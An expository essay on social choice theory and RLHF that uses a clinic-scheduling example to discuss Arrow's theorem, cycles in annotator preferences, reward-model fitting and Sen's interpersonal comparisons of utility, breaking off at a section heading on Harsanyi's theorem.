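In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to annotators who rank a model's outputs. Mishra concluded that there is no unique voting rule by which developers can train a model through RLHF and treat every annotator equally. Mishra also made the stronger claim that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". That claim rests instead on Sen's liberal paradox, a theorem about matters that belong to one person alone. A later section covers this theorem.

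Arrow's theorem excludes rules that meet all four of its conditions, but many rules meet three. The Borda count, for example, treats all annotators equally, always returns a ranking and respects unanimous preferences, failing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Developers could agree on one of these rules, but they can't claim that it has no drawbacks.

Mishra's example contains a mistake. In the example, 30 per cent of annotators rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Mishra says that plurality voting selects output 1 and majority voting selects output 2. But output 2 has the most first places, so it wins under plurality. Majority voting selects no output, because output 1 beats output 2 with 55 per cent, output 2 beats output 3 with 75 per cent, and output 3 beats output 1 with 70 per cent.

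A chatbot only has to give an answer, but dropping the requirement of a complete ranking doesn't by itself remove the problem. Conitzer and colleagues point to a similar theorem for rules that choose a single winner or a set of acceptable alternatives. Sen proved in 1993 that an impossibility exactly like Arrow's remains even if the collective choices don't have to be consistent with each other. In any case, a reward model scores every response, so it produces a complete ranking whether or not the developer wants one. A chatbot can also choose between answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the majorities, as a later section discusses.

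Unrestricted domain is easier to question. Arrow showed that every rule breaks one of his conditions for some set of preferences, but a rule could still work in nearly every case a developer meets. If annotators all want correct arithmetic, for example, majority voting is enough. But developers choose a training method before they know what users will ask, and they can't confine users to topics on which people's preferences can be combined consistently. So it matters how often cycles occur in practice.

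One model does not have to serve everyone, either. Mishra recommends building models for particular groups of users, and people can already choose their own settings for tone or length without imposing them on others. This works when an answer affects only the person who asked. But a clinic's patients share one appointment book, and a developer deciding whether its model should help write malware has to consider the victims as well as the users. Members of a narrower group may also disagree, and then somebody still has to combine their preferences.

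Mishra's other recommendation, that developers publish their voting rule, doesn't depend on any claim of impossibility. A developer that works only from rankings gives up at least one of Arrow's conditions, and outsiders can judge that choice only if the developer discloses it.

### How often majorities form a cycle

Liu and colleagues proved that, leaving ties aside, a reward model's scores can match every majority preference between responses if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. In a cycle, each response would need a higher score than the next, all the way back to the first, which is impossible. Without a cycle, the preferences rank the responses, and any scores that descend in that order will match. Liu and colleagues also showed that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

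If three annotators each pick one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues get about 6 per cent by randomly drawing the share of a population that holds each ranking. But ten responses contain 120 triples, so three annotators who rank them at random will produce an average of 6.7 cyclic triples.

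For n responses and a fixed number of annotators, at least three, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches certainty very fast as responses are added. Their theorem covers annotators who rank at random, and also a less extreme case, the *Luce model*. There each response has a weight, and an annotator fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights have to stay within fixed bounds.

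In the Luce model, all annotators draw independently from the same weights, so they differ only by chance, whereas the clinic's groups want different things. Suppose one response has twice the weight of another. Each annotator then prefers it with probability two thirds, and a majority of three annotators gets the order wrong 26 per cent of the time. With 101 annotators, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand times. If the weights all differ and the list of responses is fixed, adding annotators makes the cycles disappear. The theorem covers the opposite situation, in which a few people rank an ever longer list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few responses.

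A cycle may also do little harm. If A, B and C form a cycle but a majority prefers D to each of them, D is still the natural choice. Liu and colleagues show that such a winner also becomes unlikely as the list grows, but more slowly. With three annotators, its probability is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so a list 100 times as long makes a winner about a tenth as likely.

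Records of real votes are much more reassuring, at least for public elections. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that one candidate beat each of the others by a majority in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. One option did so in only 73.6 per cent of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service.

Some elections lack an outright majority winner only because of ties. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found an outright majority winner in 86 per cent of its elections, and in another 8 per cent an alternative that tied with some rivals but lost to none. In the remaining 6 per cent, every alternative lost to another, which requires a cycle. Among rankings of cities, that share was 35 per cent. All these figures understate how often a reward model would be unable to match every majority preference,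 because an election with a clear winner can still have a cycle among the other alternatives.

Evidence on judgments of AI output is thinner. *TASTE* (2026) examined designers' rankings of AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, with 80 cases for each. Random rankings would produce cycles in 21.1 per cent of cases, or about 17 out of 80. The rate was at or below that level on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four. *TASTE* argues that this rules out factions among the designers and suggests a weak shared ordering with individual noise. The shared ordering is plausible, but the case against factions is weaker. If 60 per cent of designers rank three designs in one order and 40 per cent in exactly the reverse order, the majority preference follows the first order and has no cycle, even though the designers are split into two opposed factions.

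*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, an exam-style test for language models. Its voters were measures of performance, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, rather than people. It also counted a subject as cyclic if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models. The result is therefore a reason for caution about rankings of models, but it doesn't show how often annotators' preferences cycle.

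### Fitting one reward to conflicting judgments

A reward model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and calculates a score from that list. Two responses with the same representation therefore get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, studied how this affects the problem of cycles.

Their introductory example has the same majorities as the clinic's, two to one around a loop. Standard RLHF uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the difference between two scores determines the odds that people prefer one response to the other. Odds of two to one require a difference of log 2, or about 0.69. So x has to score 0.69 more than y, y 0.69 more than z, and z 0.69 more than x. These differences add up to 2.08, but score differences around a loop always add up to zero. The best fit gives all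 three policies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

A representation that can't distinguish x from z also predicts an even split between them, but for a different reason. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error always divides into error from merging different responses and error from fitting a single set of scores to preferences between the responses it still distinguishes. They tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot conversations. As representations became more detailed, the merging error shrank and the fitting error grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and they conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse.

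That conclusion is doubtful as a general warning. A reward model that can distinguish more responses can still give them the same scores as before, so its best possible fit to the same comparisons can't get worse. If the total error rises, the cause must be how the scores were fitted or some limit on which scores are allowed, and the main theorem does impose such a limit. The claim that a better representation cannot remove the error caused by a cycle is more secure.

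The growing second part doesn't show that the joke or sushi preferences contain cycles, either. If 60 per cent of people prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 69 per cent prefer A to C. If 90 per cent actually do, no scores fit all three figures exactly, even though the majorities don't form a cycle. To find out whether its annotators' preferences cycle, a developer would have to get enough people to compare the same three responses in all three pairings, and count the majorities.

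## Deciding how far gains and losses can be compared between people

The clinic's table contains utilities as well as rankings, and Sen gets around Arrow's theorem by using the utilities. So far, one point of utility has meant the same benefit in every group. Suppose instead that the members of group 1 express themselves more strongly than everyone else, and the clinic corrects for this by dividing their utilities by 4. The totals become 11 for x (shortest average wait), 11.75 for y (evening hours) and 10.75 for z (home visits), so the utilitarian sum now picks y instead of x. Dividing by 4 doesn't change group 1's ranking or the proportions between its gains. Nobody could tell from group 1 alone whether 20, 7 and 3 or 5, 1.75 and 0.75 are the right numbers, but the clinic's decision depends on which are right.

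### Social welfare functionals and invariance

Arrow's rules take everyone's rankings as input. Sen generalised them to *social welfare functionals*, which take everyone's utilities. Let uᵢ(x) be person i's utility under alternative x. A functional F assigns to every profile u = (u₁, …, uₙ) a complete and transitive ranking of the alternatives, F(u). Arrow's other conditions need little change. For instance, independence of irrelevant alternatives requires F to order a and b the same way in any two profiles where each person's utility for a is unchanged and so is their utility for b. The sum, maximin and the Borda count are all functionals, though the Borda count uses only the order of each person's utilities.

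Sen then adds an *invariance condition*, which requires F to return the same ranking for any two profiles that differ only in ways that carry no real information. Similarly, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers but not which town is warmer. Roberts describes the condition as sorting all possible profiles into sets of equivalent profiles. The fewer comparisons between people one accepts, the larger these sets become and the fewer functionals satisfy the condition.

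The table lists the main classes. In the formulas, b is a positive number, and a subscript i means the number may differ from person to person.

| Class | Changes that must not affect the ranking | A statement that becomes meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | A separate increasing function for each person | Group 1 prefers x to y |
| Cardinal, no comparison | uᵢ becomes aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ | Group 1 gains more from z to y to x in the second step than in the first |
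| Level comparability | One increasing function for everyone | Under x, group 2 is worse off than group 3 |
| Unit comparability | uᵢ becomes aᵢ + b·uᵢ | In a move from y to x, group 1 gains more than group 2 loses |
| Full comparability | uᵢ becomes a + b·uᵢ | Both of the statements about levels and units |

Economists can measure cardinal utility without comparing people by offering lotteries. Suppose members of group 1 are indifferent between getting y for certain and a lottery that gives x with a probability of 4/17, about 24 per cent, and z otherwise. Then y lies 4/17 of the way from z to x on their scale, which fits utilities of 3 for z, 7 for y and 20 for x. But Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) point out in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves that person's preferences between lotteries unchanged.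 The lotteries therefore can't show how many of group 2's points are worth one of group 1's.

Even full comparability can't distinguish a population in misery from one in comfort, because adding 10 to everyone's utility under every policy preserves all comparisons of levels and gains. Distinguishing them requires a meaningful zero, such as a level of care below which patients are in danger. With such a zero, it makes sense to say that under x, group 1 is four times as far above the danger level as group 3.

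When more comparisons are accepted, fewer changes count as harmless, so a rule that passes the test for unit comparability also passes the test for full comparability. In an appendix listing the classes, *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) states this implication backwards. The paper's main proposal applies Sen's framework directly to AI. It defines an aligned agent as one that always takes the actions that maximise expected discounted social welfare over time, with welfare measured by a social welfare functional. An engineer building such an agent would have to decide which comparisons between citizens to accept before "welfare" had a definite meaning.

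### Testing the sum and maximin

Three changes to the clinic's utilities show what the sum and maximin each assume.

| Change | Sums for x, y, z | Sum picks | Lowest for x, y, z | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26, 17, 13 | x | 1, 2, 3 | z |
| Divide group 1's utilities by 4 | 11, 11.75, 10.75 | y | 1, 1.75, 0.75 | y |
| Take the natural logarithm of every utility | 4.61, 4.72, 4.28 | y | 0, 0.69, 1.10 | z |
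| Add 10 to the utilities of groups 2 and 3 | 46, 37, 33 | x | 11, 7, 3 | x |

If nobody can compare utilities between groups, dividing one group's numbers by 4 should make no difference. But it changes the choice under both rules, so neither rule is defensible without some comparison.

Taking logarithms preserves every comparison of levels, because the logarithm is an increasing function and the clinic applies it to everyone. The worst-off group stays worst off, so maximin still picks z. But logarithms shrink the gap between 20 and 7 much more than the gap between 2 and 1, and the sum depends on gaps. A clinic that knows only who is worse off than whom therefore has no basis for adding up utilities.

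Adding 10 to groups 2 and 3 instead raises every policy's total by 20, so the sum gives the same ranking as before. But maximin switches to x, because group 1 is now the worst-off group under y and z. To use maximin, the clinic therefore needs to know how well off each group is compared with the others, not only how much each group gains from a change of policy. These tests exclude some rules, and the next section sets out which rules each class allows.

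### Why cardinal utilities alone do not escape Arrow's theorem

Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal utilities are not enough to avoid a dictator if they cannot be compared between people. His result, Theorem 8*2 in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, extends Arrow's theorem to such utilities. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call the combined result the Arrow–Sen impossibility.

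The clinic's choice between x and y shows why the gaps between utilities don't help. Group 1's utilities for x and y are 20 and 7. Subtracting 7 from all of group 1's utilities and then dividing them by 13 turns these two into 1 and 0. Similar changes turn group 2's 1 and 8 into 0 and 1, and group 3's 5 and 2 into 1 and 0. Without comparability, the ranking must stay the same after all these changes.

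The same procedure produces the same ones and zeros for x and y in any other profile where groups 1 and 3 prefer x and group 2 prefers y, however strong or weak those preferences are. Independence requires F to order x and y using only the groups' utilities for those two policies, so F must give the same order in all these profiles. F therefore depends only on who prefers which policy, which makes it one of Arrow's rules and subject to his theorem.

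As Roberts explains, comparing two gaps on one person's scale requires at least three alternatives, and independence prevents the third from influencing how F orders the other two.

Ordinal comparisons of levels succeed where cardinal gaps fail. From x and y together, the three groups get utilities of 20, 8, 7, 5, 2 and 1. Applying one increasing function to all six can't change their order, so group 2 under x remains in the worst position. This is enough for maximin to meet all of Arrow's conditions:

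- It gives each alternative one number, the lowest utility, so it always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone prefers a to b, then whoever is worst off under a would be even worse off under b, so a ranks higher.
- It orders a and b using only the utilities people get from those two.
- The worst-off person changes with the alternatives and the profile, so nobody is a dictator.

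Unit comparability is also enough, since ranking options by the sum of utilities meets the same conditions. So escaping Arrow's theorem requires some comparison of utility between people, however finely each person's utility is measured.

The Nash product still picks y when group 1's utilities are divided by 4, because every product is also divided by 4, giving 25, 28 and 18. But this is not a counterexample, because the Nash product's benchmark acts as a third alternative, so its ranking of x and y violates independence. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, consider this acceptable in engineering, where there is often a natural benchmark such as minimal service or a fallback policy. The exception to independence is limited, since only one fixed benchmark may influence the ranking, but the clinic would need a reason for choosing that benchmark.

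### Partial comparability

The invariance conditions treat each kind of comparison as either meaningful or meaningless. Roberts separates meaningless comparisons from meaningful ones that we lack the information to make. The clinic's problem is mostly a lack of information. It has some idea of how much a long wait harms a day worker compared with a retired person, but it can't put an exact figure on the difference.

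Sen (1970) observed in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* that economists had concentrated on two extremes, full comparability and none, although people often make judgments that fit neither. In his standard example, the burning of Rome, one can accept that the emperor Nero gained less than all the other Romans together lost, without knowing the exact exchange rate between Nero's utility and anyone else's. Suppose Nero gained 1,000 points of utility and 500,000 other Romans lost 10 points each. The fire lowered total utility unless a point for Nero was worth at least 5,000 times as much as a point for anyone else. A person can be very unsure of the true rate and still be confident that it is below 5,000.

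Sen's method, which he calls *partial comparability*, gives each person a weight that is known only within a range. One alternative ranks above another if its weighted total is higher for every combination of weights in the range. To compare x with y in the clinic, calculate

13w₁ − 7w₂ + 3w₃,

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the groups' weights and the coefficients are what each group gains or loses in moving from y to x. The margin is smallest when the gaining groups have the lowest permitted weight and the losing group has the highest. With weights between 0.8 and 1.25, that gives 10.4 − 8.75 + 2.4 = 4.05. The result is positive, so x ranks above y whatever the exact weights are.

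| Range of each weight | Smallest margin of x over y | Smallest margin of y over z | Smallest margin of x over z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 9 | 4 | 13 | x, y, z |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 4.05 | 1.4 | 8.6 | x, y, z |
| 0.5 to 2 | −6 | −4 | 0.5 | Only x above z |

The range from 0.8 to 1.25 allows a point in one group to be worth up to 1.56 times a point in another. Even with that much uncertainty, the clinic gets the same complete ranking as with exact weights. This supports the claim in Sen's Nobel lecture that limited comparability is often enough for a decision.

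With the range from 0.5 to 2, a point in one group may be worth four times a point in another. This range includes the correction for group 1's strong language, since weights of 0.5, 2 and 2 have the same effect as dividing group 1's utilities by 4. Those weights put y above x, while equal weights put x above y, so the two policies are now unranked. The same happens to y and z, which leaves x above z as the only ranking.

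Mathematicians call a transitive ranking that may have gaps a *quasi-ordering*. Sen set out the formal theory in *Aggregation Quasi-Orderings*, a chapter of his 1970 book. According to *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010), these rankings settle more cases than the Pareto principle and fewer than the utilitarian sum. In the clinic example, the Pareto principle can't rank any of the policies, while the utilitarian sum ranks them all.

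Widening the range of weights can remove rankings but never add or reverse them. If the clinic lets every weight vary between 1/k and k, the ranking of y over z disappears when k reaches 1.41, x over y at 1.51, and x over z at 2.06. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, obtained a similar nested sequence by letting a person's influence vary with the alternatives. Someone who feels more strongly about a pair than some norm gets a larger say over that pair.

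Under partial comparability, somebody still has to choose the limits on the weights, and that choice can decide the outcome. For example, x ranks above z by half a point when the maximum weight is 2, but no longer ranks above z when the maximum is 2.1 and the minimum is 1/2.1. The clinic could not defend an exact exchange rate, and the exact limits it uses instead may be no easier to defend.

The clinic can partly avoid this by reporting the weight ratios at which a ranking would change. If groups 2 and 3 have equal weights, x beats z unless a point for either group is worth more than 4.25 times a point for group 1. If groups 1 and 3 have equal weights, x beats y unless a point for group 2 is worth more than 2.29 times a point for group 1 or 3. Patients and staff can debate whether those ratios are plausible without first agreeing on a range.

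### Acting on an incomplete ranking

An alternative is *best* if it is at least as good as every other one, and *maximal* if no other alternative is better. When some alternatives are unranked, an alternative can be maximal without being best. With weights between 0.8 and 1.25, x is best and is the only maximal policy. With weights between 0.5 and 2, the clinic has no best policy, but both x and y are maximal. Policy z is not maximal, because x is better.

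In the old story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it has no reason to prefer either. If the donkey can't rank the haystacks, neither is best, but both are maximal, since no option is better than either one. Starving is worse than eating from either haystack, yet the donkey would starve under a rule that requires a best alternative, whereas it could eat under a rule that allows any maximal choice.

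Unranked alternatives differ from tied ones. If y were tied with both x and z, transitivity would make x and z tie as well, but x ranks above z. A system that treats unranked policies as interchangeable could therefore switch from x to y because neither is better, then from y to z for the same reason, and end up with a policy that ranks below the one it started with. To prevent this, the system has to keep a record of the policies it gave up and reject a switch to anything worse than one of them that is still available.

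Since x and y are unranked, a scheduling system could reasonably choose either policy, perhaps by lottery or by taking turns so that the same group does not lose every time. It could also ask for more information. Given the ratio of 2.29, its designers need evidence on whether evening hours matter more than twice as much to group 2 as a point of benefit does to the others, and can leave the other exchange rates vague. Or it could keep both policies open, for example by trying evening hours two days a week before the clinic signs a long lease or changes staff contracts. A chatbot can often keep both options open more easily, by giving two answers and letting the user pick.

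Waiting for more evidence, however, benefits the groups that are suited by whatever timetable the clinic runs in the meantime. Asking patients more questions also takes time from people who may have little to spare.

Sen defends incomplete rankings as an accurate account of what people can justify. It would be wrong to withhold judgment about Nero's fire because other comparisons are difficult, or to invent precise answers for the difficult ones. Pivato cites *The Idea of Justice* (2009) among the works in which Sen argues that a complete ranking may be impossible, unnecessary or even inappropriate. Conflicting values and ideas of justice may make some gaps inevitable in a diverse society. People can still agree on many public decisions, such as Pivato's examples of disaster relief and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

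One objection to this is that the system's choices complete the ranking anyway. Pivato reports a 1973 argument by Arrow that an agent needs a complete order to get unambiguous answers to its decision problems. The clinic will still follow one timetable. If its system always chooses x when x and y are unranked, it behaves exactly like a system that ranks x above y, and group 2 goes without evening hours either way.

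The objection is right about behaviour, so developers need to specify what a system does in unranked cases. But a record of choices doesn't show how well supported they were. If the clinic tells patients that the evidence excludes z, and that it chose x over y by lottery, a patient who wanted evening hours knows that new evidence could change the decision and that she could reasonably ask for a different procedure. A single score hides the difference between excluding z on evidence and rejecting y by lottery, because it simply ranks x above both.

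Engineers could preserve the distinction by giving a system several scores instead of one. Because the weighted total is linear in the weights, they only need to check combinations in which each group has either its highest or its lowest weight. Three groups give eight combinations. If the same policy scores highest under all eight, the system can act on the ranking. Otherwise, it can follow the procedure the clinic has chosen for unranked cases. The number of combinations doubles with each additional group, but to compare just two policies, engineers can check only the least favourable weights, as in the table.

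### Common physical units

Any range of weights needs some justification, and the simplest is a physical unit that applies to everyone. In Gonczarowski and Segev's example of road traffic, researchers can add up drivers' travel times because each driver's loss is measured in minutes. They can then prove, for a large class of road networks, that when drivers choose their own routes, their total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest achievable total.

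But Hall and colleagues list transport among the cases where engineers may be unable to compare losses between people, because people value their time differently. Both views can be right, depending on what the calculation is for. Total minutes measure delay, but they measure lost well-being only if a minute's delay does about the same harm to everyone. In the clinic, an extra half hour in the waiting room might cost someone in group 2 half an hour's pay but do a retired patient very little harm.

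Hall and colleagues consider a similar problem with solar panels. When households generate more electricity than the local grid can carry, an operator has to cut some of their output. If all the households have identical installations and pay the same tariff, the operator can reasonably treat a lost kilowatt as the same loss for each and minimise the total cut. If the households differ in ways the operator can't check, the operator can't assume that a lost kilowatt harms them equally. Hall and colleagues recommend that designers state in the design specification which comparisons they accept and why. This would help with AI systems too, because outsiders could then challenge the claim that the households, or the annotators, are alike.

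### Questionnaires and judgments about other people

Researchers can also ask people how well off they are, or infer it from what they buy. In his Nobel lecture, Sen mentions studies that looked for regularities in people's answers to questions about relative well-being, studies of spending patterns, and a Scandinavian tradition of comparing living conditions. He admits that each method is easy to fault.

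The philosopher Donald Davidson offered a more general reason to think such comparisons are possible. As Sen reports his argument, it is hard to see how anyone could understand another person's mind without comparing it with their own. If so, people who understand one another can probably compare their feelings at least roughly.

People change a great deal over a lifetime, but they still compare their present with their remembered past, as in "I enjoy playing piano now more than I did as a teenager". They also make such comparisons when they plan. Someone who saves money for old age is betting that an older self with different tastes will get more from it. Pivato argues that if people can compare such different states of mind within one life, they can plausibly make at least some comparisons with other people's.

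The step from oneself to others is the weaker part of this argument. A pianist can remember being a teenager but not being a stranger. Memory can also mislead, so even comparisons within one life may be unreliable. The argument does support crude comparisons in clear cases. Pivato imagines Zara, who is healthy and safe, and Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp. Hardly anyone would hesitate to say that Zara is better off, but they would be less confident about two people in similar circumstances. This fits partial comparability well. It could justify a wide range of weights for the clinic, but probably not one as narrow as 0.8 to 1.25.

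Comparisons can also be value judgments. Sen notes that someone then has to combine the different judgments people make, which is another social choice problem. The clinic could ask patients how much evening hours matter to day workers compared with other patients' needs, but day workers and retired patients may give different answers. It would then need one rule to turn those answers into weights and another to combine patients' preferences using the weights. If some comparisons have a factual basis, as when one person is clearly more miserable than another, evidence can settle at least part of the disagreement.

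### Fixed scales from 0 to 1

A common shortcut is to give everyone the same scale, with 0 for each person's worst alternative and 1 for their best. In the clinic, group 1's utilities for x, y and z become 1, 0.24 and 0. Group 2's become 0, 1 and 0.43, and group 3's become 0.75, 0 and 1. The totals are 1.75 for x, 1.24 for y and 1.43 for z, so x still wins, but z now beats y.

This prevents group 1 from gaining influence by using larger numbers, since dividing its utilities by 4 does not change the scaled values. It also erases real differences in what is at stake. Group 1's range of 17 points counts the same as group 3's range of 4, even if the original points stood for equal benefits. A patient who barely cares about the timetable gets as much influence as one whose treatment depends on it.

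The scale also depends on which alternatives are on the list. Suppose the clinic adds a fourth policy, w, with utilities of −14, 2 and 3. Every group prefers z to w, but adding w doubles group 1's range from 17 to 34, which raises that group's scaled utility for z from 0 to 0.5. The total for z rises to 1.93 while x stays at 1.75, so z wins. A manager who wanted home visits could therefore get them by adding w to the list.

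Arrow called this method "extremely unsatisfactory" because it lets alternatives that everyone rejects affect the result. Gonczarowski and Segev propose avoiding this problem by setting each person's scale by the range of their utilities on the *Pareto frontier*. An alternative or lottery is on the frontier if no other would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Policy w is not on the frontier because everyone prefers z, so adding it leaves the scales unchanged and x still wins. But a new policy on the frontier could still change the scales, and their version still assumes that everyone's full range on the frontier matters equally.

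The same caution applies to ratings of chatbot answers. Even if every annotator uses a scale from 1 to 7, the same rating can mean different things. One annotator may give a 7 to an answer that changed her day, and another may give it to an answer that was slightly clearer than the alternative. Berdoz and Wattenhofer also assume that everyone reports utilities between the same minimum and maximum, but they warn that this doesn't make the utilities comparable between people.

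### A common unit built from preferences

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to construct a common unit from people's preferences alone. They start with the case where each person's utility equals their money plus some personal function of other goods. Adding t pounds then raises every person's utility by t, so a utility difference of t means the same for everyone, namely the value of t extra pounds.

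Caradonna and Raines generalise this to a *virtual commodity*, which is any rule φ that changes an alternative x by an amount t to give a new alternative φₜ(x). Changing it by t and then by s must have the same effect as changing it by t + s. A virtual commodity is a unit for person i's utility if

uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

whenever the change is feasible. People's utilities are comparable, on this definition, if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them. Everyone has to want more of it, and adding the same amount to two alternatives must never reverse anyone's preference between them.

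Utilities have a common unit only if, at every point, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. Utilities fail this test if two people have identical preferences but one person's utilities are the squares of the other's. Caradonna and Raines prove that, apart from some irregular cases, utilities that pass the test are comparable. They also prove that a planner who compares gains only in the common unit, treats everyone equally and otherwise follows Arrow's conditions must maximise the sum of utilities.

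They don't claim to measure how much pleasure anyone feels. The method also has strict requirements. The alternatives must form a continuous range, which the clinic's three policies don't. Lotteries over the policies do, but they still have no common unit, because such a unit must be a change that benefits everyone. If the groups have weights of 1, 4 and 5, each policy's weighted total is 49, so every lottery also has an expected total of 49. Any shift in the probabilities that helps one group must then hurt another.

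The clinic could avoid this problem by considering changes that everyone would welcome, such as more evening hours or more home visits. But the choice of units can then change the decision. Suppose group 2 values one extra evening hour as much as three extra home visits, while group 3 values one extra home visit as much as two extra evening hours. The clinic can afford one more of either, and group 1 doesn't use the service.

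| Unit of measurement | Value of an extra evening hour | Value of an extra home visit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening hours | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/3 + 2 = 2.33 | Home visit |
| Home visits | 3 + 1/2 = 3.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Evening hour |

Both units meet the definition for groups 2 and 3, and the preferences are the same in both rows. Measuring in evening hours makes group 3's gain from a home visit look large because group 3 cares little about evening hours. Similarly, measuring in home visits makes group 2's gain from an evening hour look large.

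Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that several units may be valid and that choosing between them requires further economic or ethical reasons. For preferences over lotteries with money prizes, they show that the sum of utilities on scales of equal length and the Nash product are both sums of comparable utilities, measured in different units, so choosing a unit can amount to choosing between rules. If the clinic measures benefits in evening hours, it should still explain to group 2 why it didn't measure them in home visits.

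## Choosing the rule and its weights

The clinic can narrow its choice to a few rules by working out which comparisons it can defend. In the 1970s, economists working in Sen's framework kept Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, the Pareto principle and independence, added one invariance condition at a time, and worked out which social welfare functionals were left. Most of their theorems also assume *anonymity*, which requires the ranking to stay the same when people swap utilities. The table omits some technical conditions, such as continuity.

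| What the clinic can compare between groups | Rules that remain | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses only | A weighted sum; with anonymity, the plain sum | x with the plain sum |
| Levels only, with anonymity | The utility at one fixed position between worst off and best off | z, y or x |
| Levels only, with anonymity and an equity condition | Maximin | z |
| Nothing, but the ranking may use one fixed benchmark | The Nash product | y with the benchmark at zero |
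| Gains and levels | The average, corrected for inequality | Depends on the correction |

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved the result for the plain sum, and Roberts described the rules for full comparability in 1980.

If the clinic can compare only utility levels, it has to pick one position in the order from worst off to best off and rank policies by the utility there. If it picks the lowest position, it chooses z. At the middle position, the utilities under x, y and z are 5, 7 and 4, so it chooses y. At the highest, they are 20, 8 and 6, so it chooses x. Level comparability alone therefore doesn't rule out any of the three policies.

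An equity condition determines which position the rule should use. Under this condition, a change never makes things worse if it raises a worse-off person and lowers a better-off one, without reversing their order or affecting anyone else. A change from utilities of 1, 8 and 9 to 2, 3 and 9 qualifies, but a rule based on the middle position rejects it because the middle utility falls from 8 to 3. Among rules based on a single position, only the one that uses the lowest always satisfies the condition.

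d'Aspremont and Gevers get a similar result from a weaker ethical assumption. They require the rule to ignore the utility levels of people who are indifferent between all the alternatives, and to approve any change that helps someone and harms nobody. Only two rules then remain. *Leximin* is maximin with ties broken by the next-worst-off person, and its mirror image always starts from the best-off person instead. Anyone who finds the mirror image unacceptable is left with leximin.

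Full comparability allows compromises between the sum and maximin. One family of rules scores each policy as 1 − λ times its average utility plus λ times its lowest, so λ = 0 ranks policies like the sum and λ = 1 is maximin. In the clinic, x wins until λ reaches 0.68, and z wins after that. Another rule, based on the Gini index of inequality, here gives weights of 5, 3 and 1 to the worst-off, middle and best-off groups. It puts x ahead of y, 40 to 39.

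None of these corrections can become stricter as inequality grows. Roberts gives the example of a two-person society in which utilities of 10 and 10 are as good as 8 and 14. Under full comparability, 10 and 10 must then also be as good as 6 and 18, because doubling every distance from 10 cannot change the ranking. Someone who accepts moderate but not extreme inequality needs a fixed reference point on the utility scale, such as a meaningful zero.

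### Why comparing gains leads to the sum

The proof for the sum is short. Independence and the Pareto principle together imply that a rule can consider only the policies' utilities, not any other feature of them. The rest of the argument, which d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted from the mathematician John Milnor, repeats two steps. To illustrate them, we can compare policy y, with utilities of 7, 8 and 2, to an invented policy v with utilities of 3, 4 and 10 and the same total of 17.

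| Move | y | v |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7, 8, 2 | 3, 4, 10 |
| Sort each list | 2, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 10 |
| Subtract 2, 4 and 8 from both | 0, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 2 |
| Sort again | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Subtract 0, 0 and 2 from both | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Sort again | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Anonymity allows the sorting because it doesn't matter who gets which utility. Unit comparability allows the subtraction because taking the same amount from one person's utility under both policies doesn't change that person's gain or loss. Neither step affects the ranking, and the two lists end up identical, so y and v must be tied.

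For the same reason, any two policies with equal totals tie. If the totals differ, we can rank the policies using the Pareto principle. Policy z totals 13, so raising every group's utility under z by 4/3 produces a tie with y. Every group prefers this improved z to the original, so y ranks above the original z.

If only levels were comparable, subtracting different amounts from different people's utilities would not be allowed, because taking 2 from one person's utility and 8 from another's can change who is worse off. The subtraction also removes all information about how well off people are to begin with, which is why the sum ignores inequality.

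The theorem also assumes that gains come as numbers. Suppose the clinic knew only that, in a move from x to z, group 1 loses more than group 2 gains, and group 2 gains more than group 3 does. It could not tell whether group 1's loss exceeds the two gains combined. Roberts proves that if a rule may use only the order, by size, of gains and losses between the two policies it is ranking, it must either follow a dictator or give two people equal weight and ignore everyone else. To add up gains, the clinic must compare them with gains from other policies, for instance by finding a fourth policy that would give group 2 a further gain equal to group 3's.

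### Harsanyi's theorem and Sen's objection

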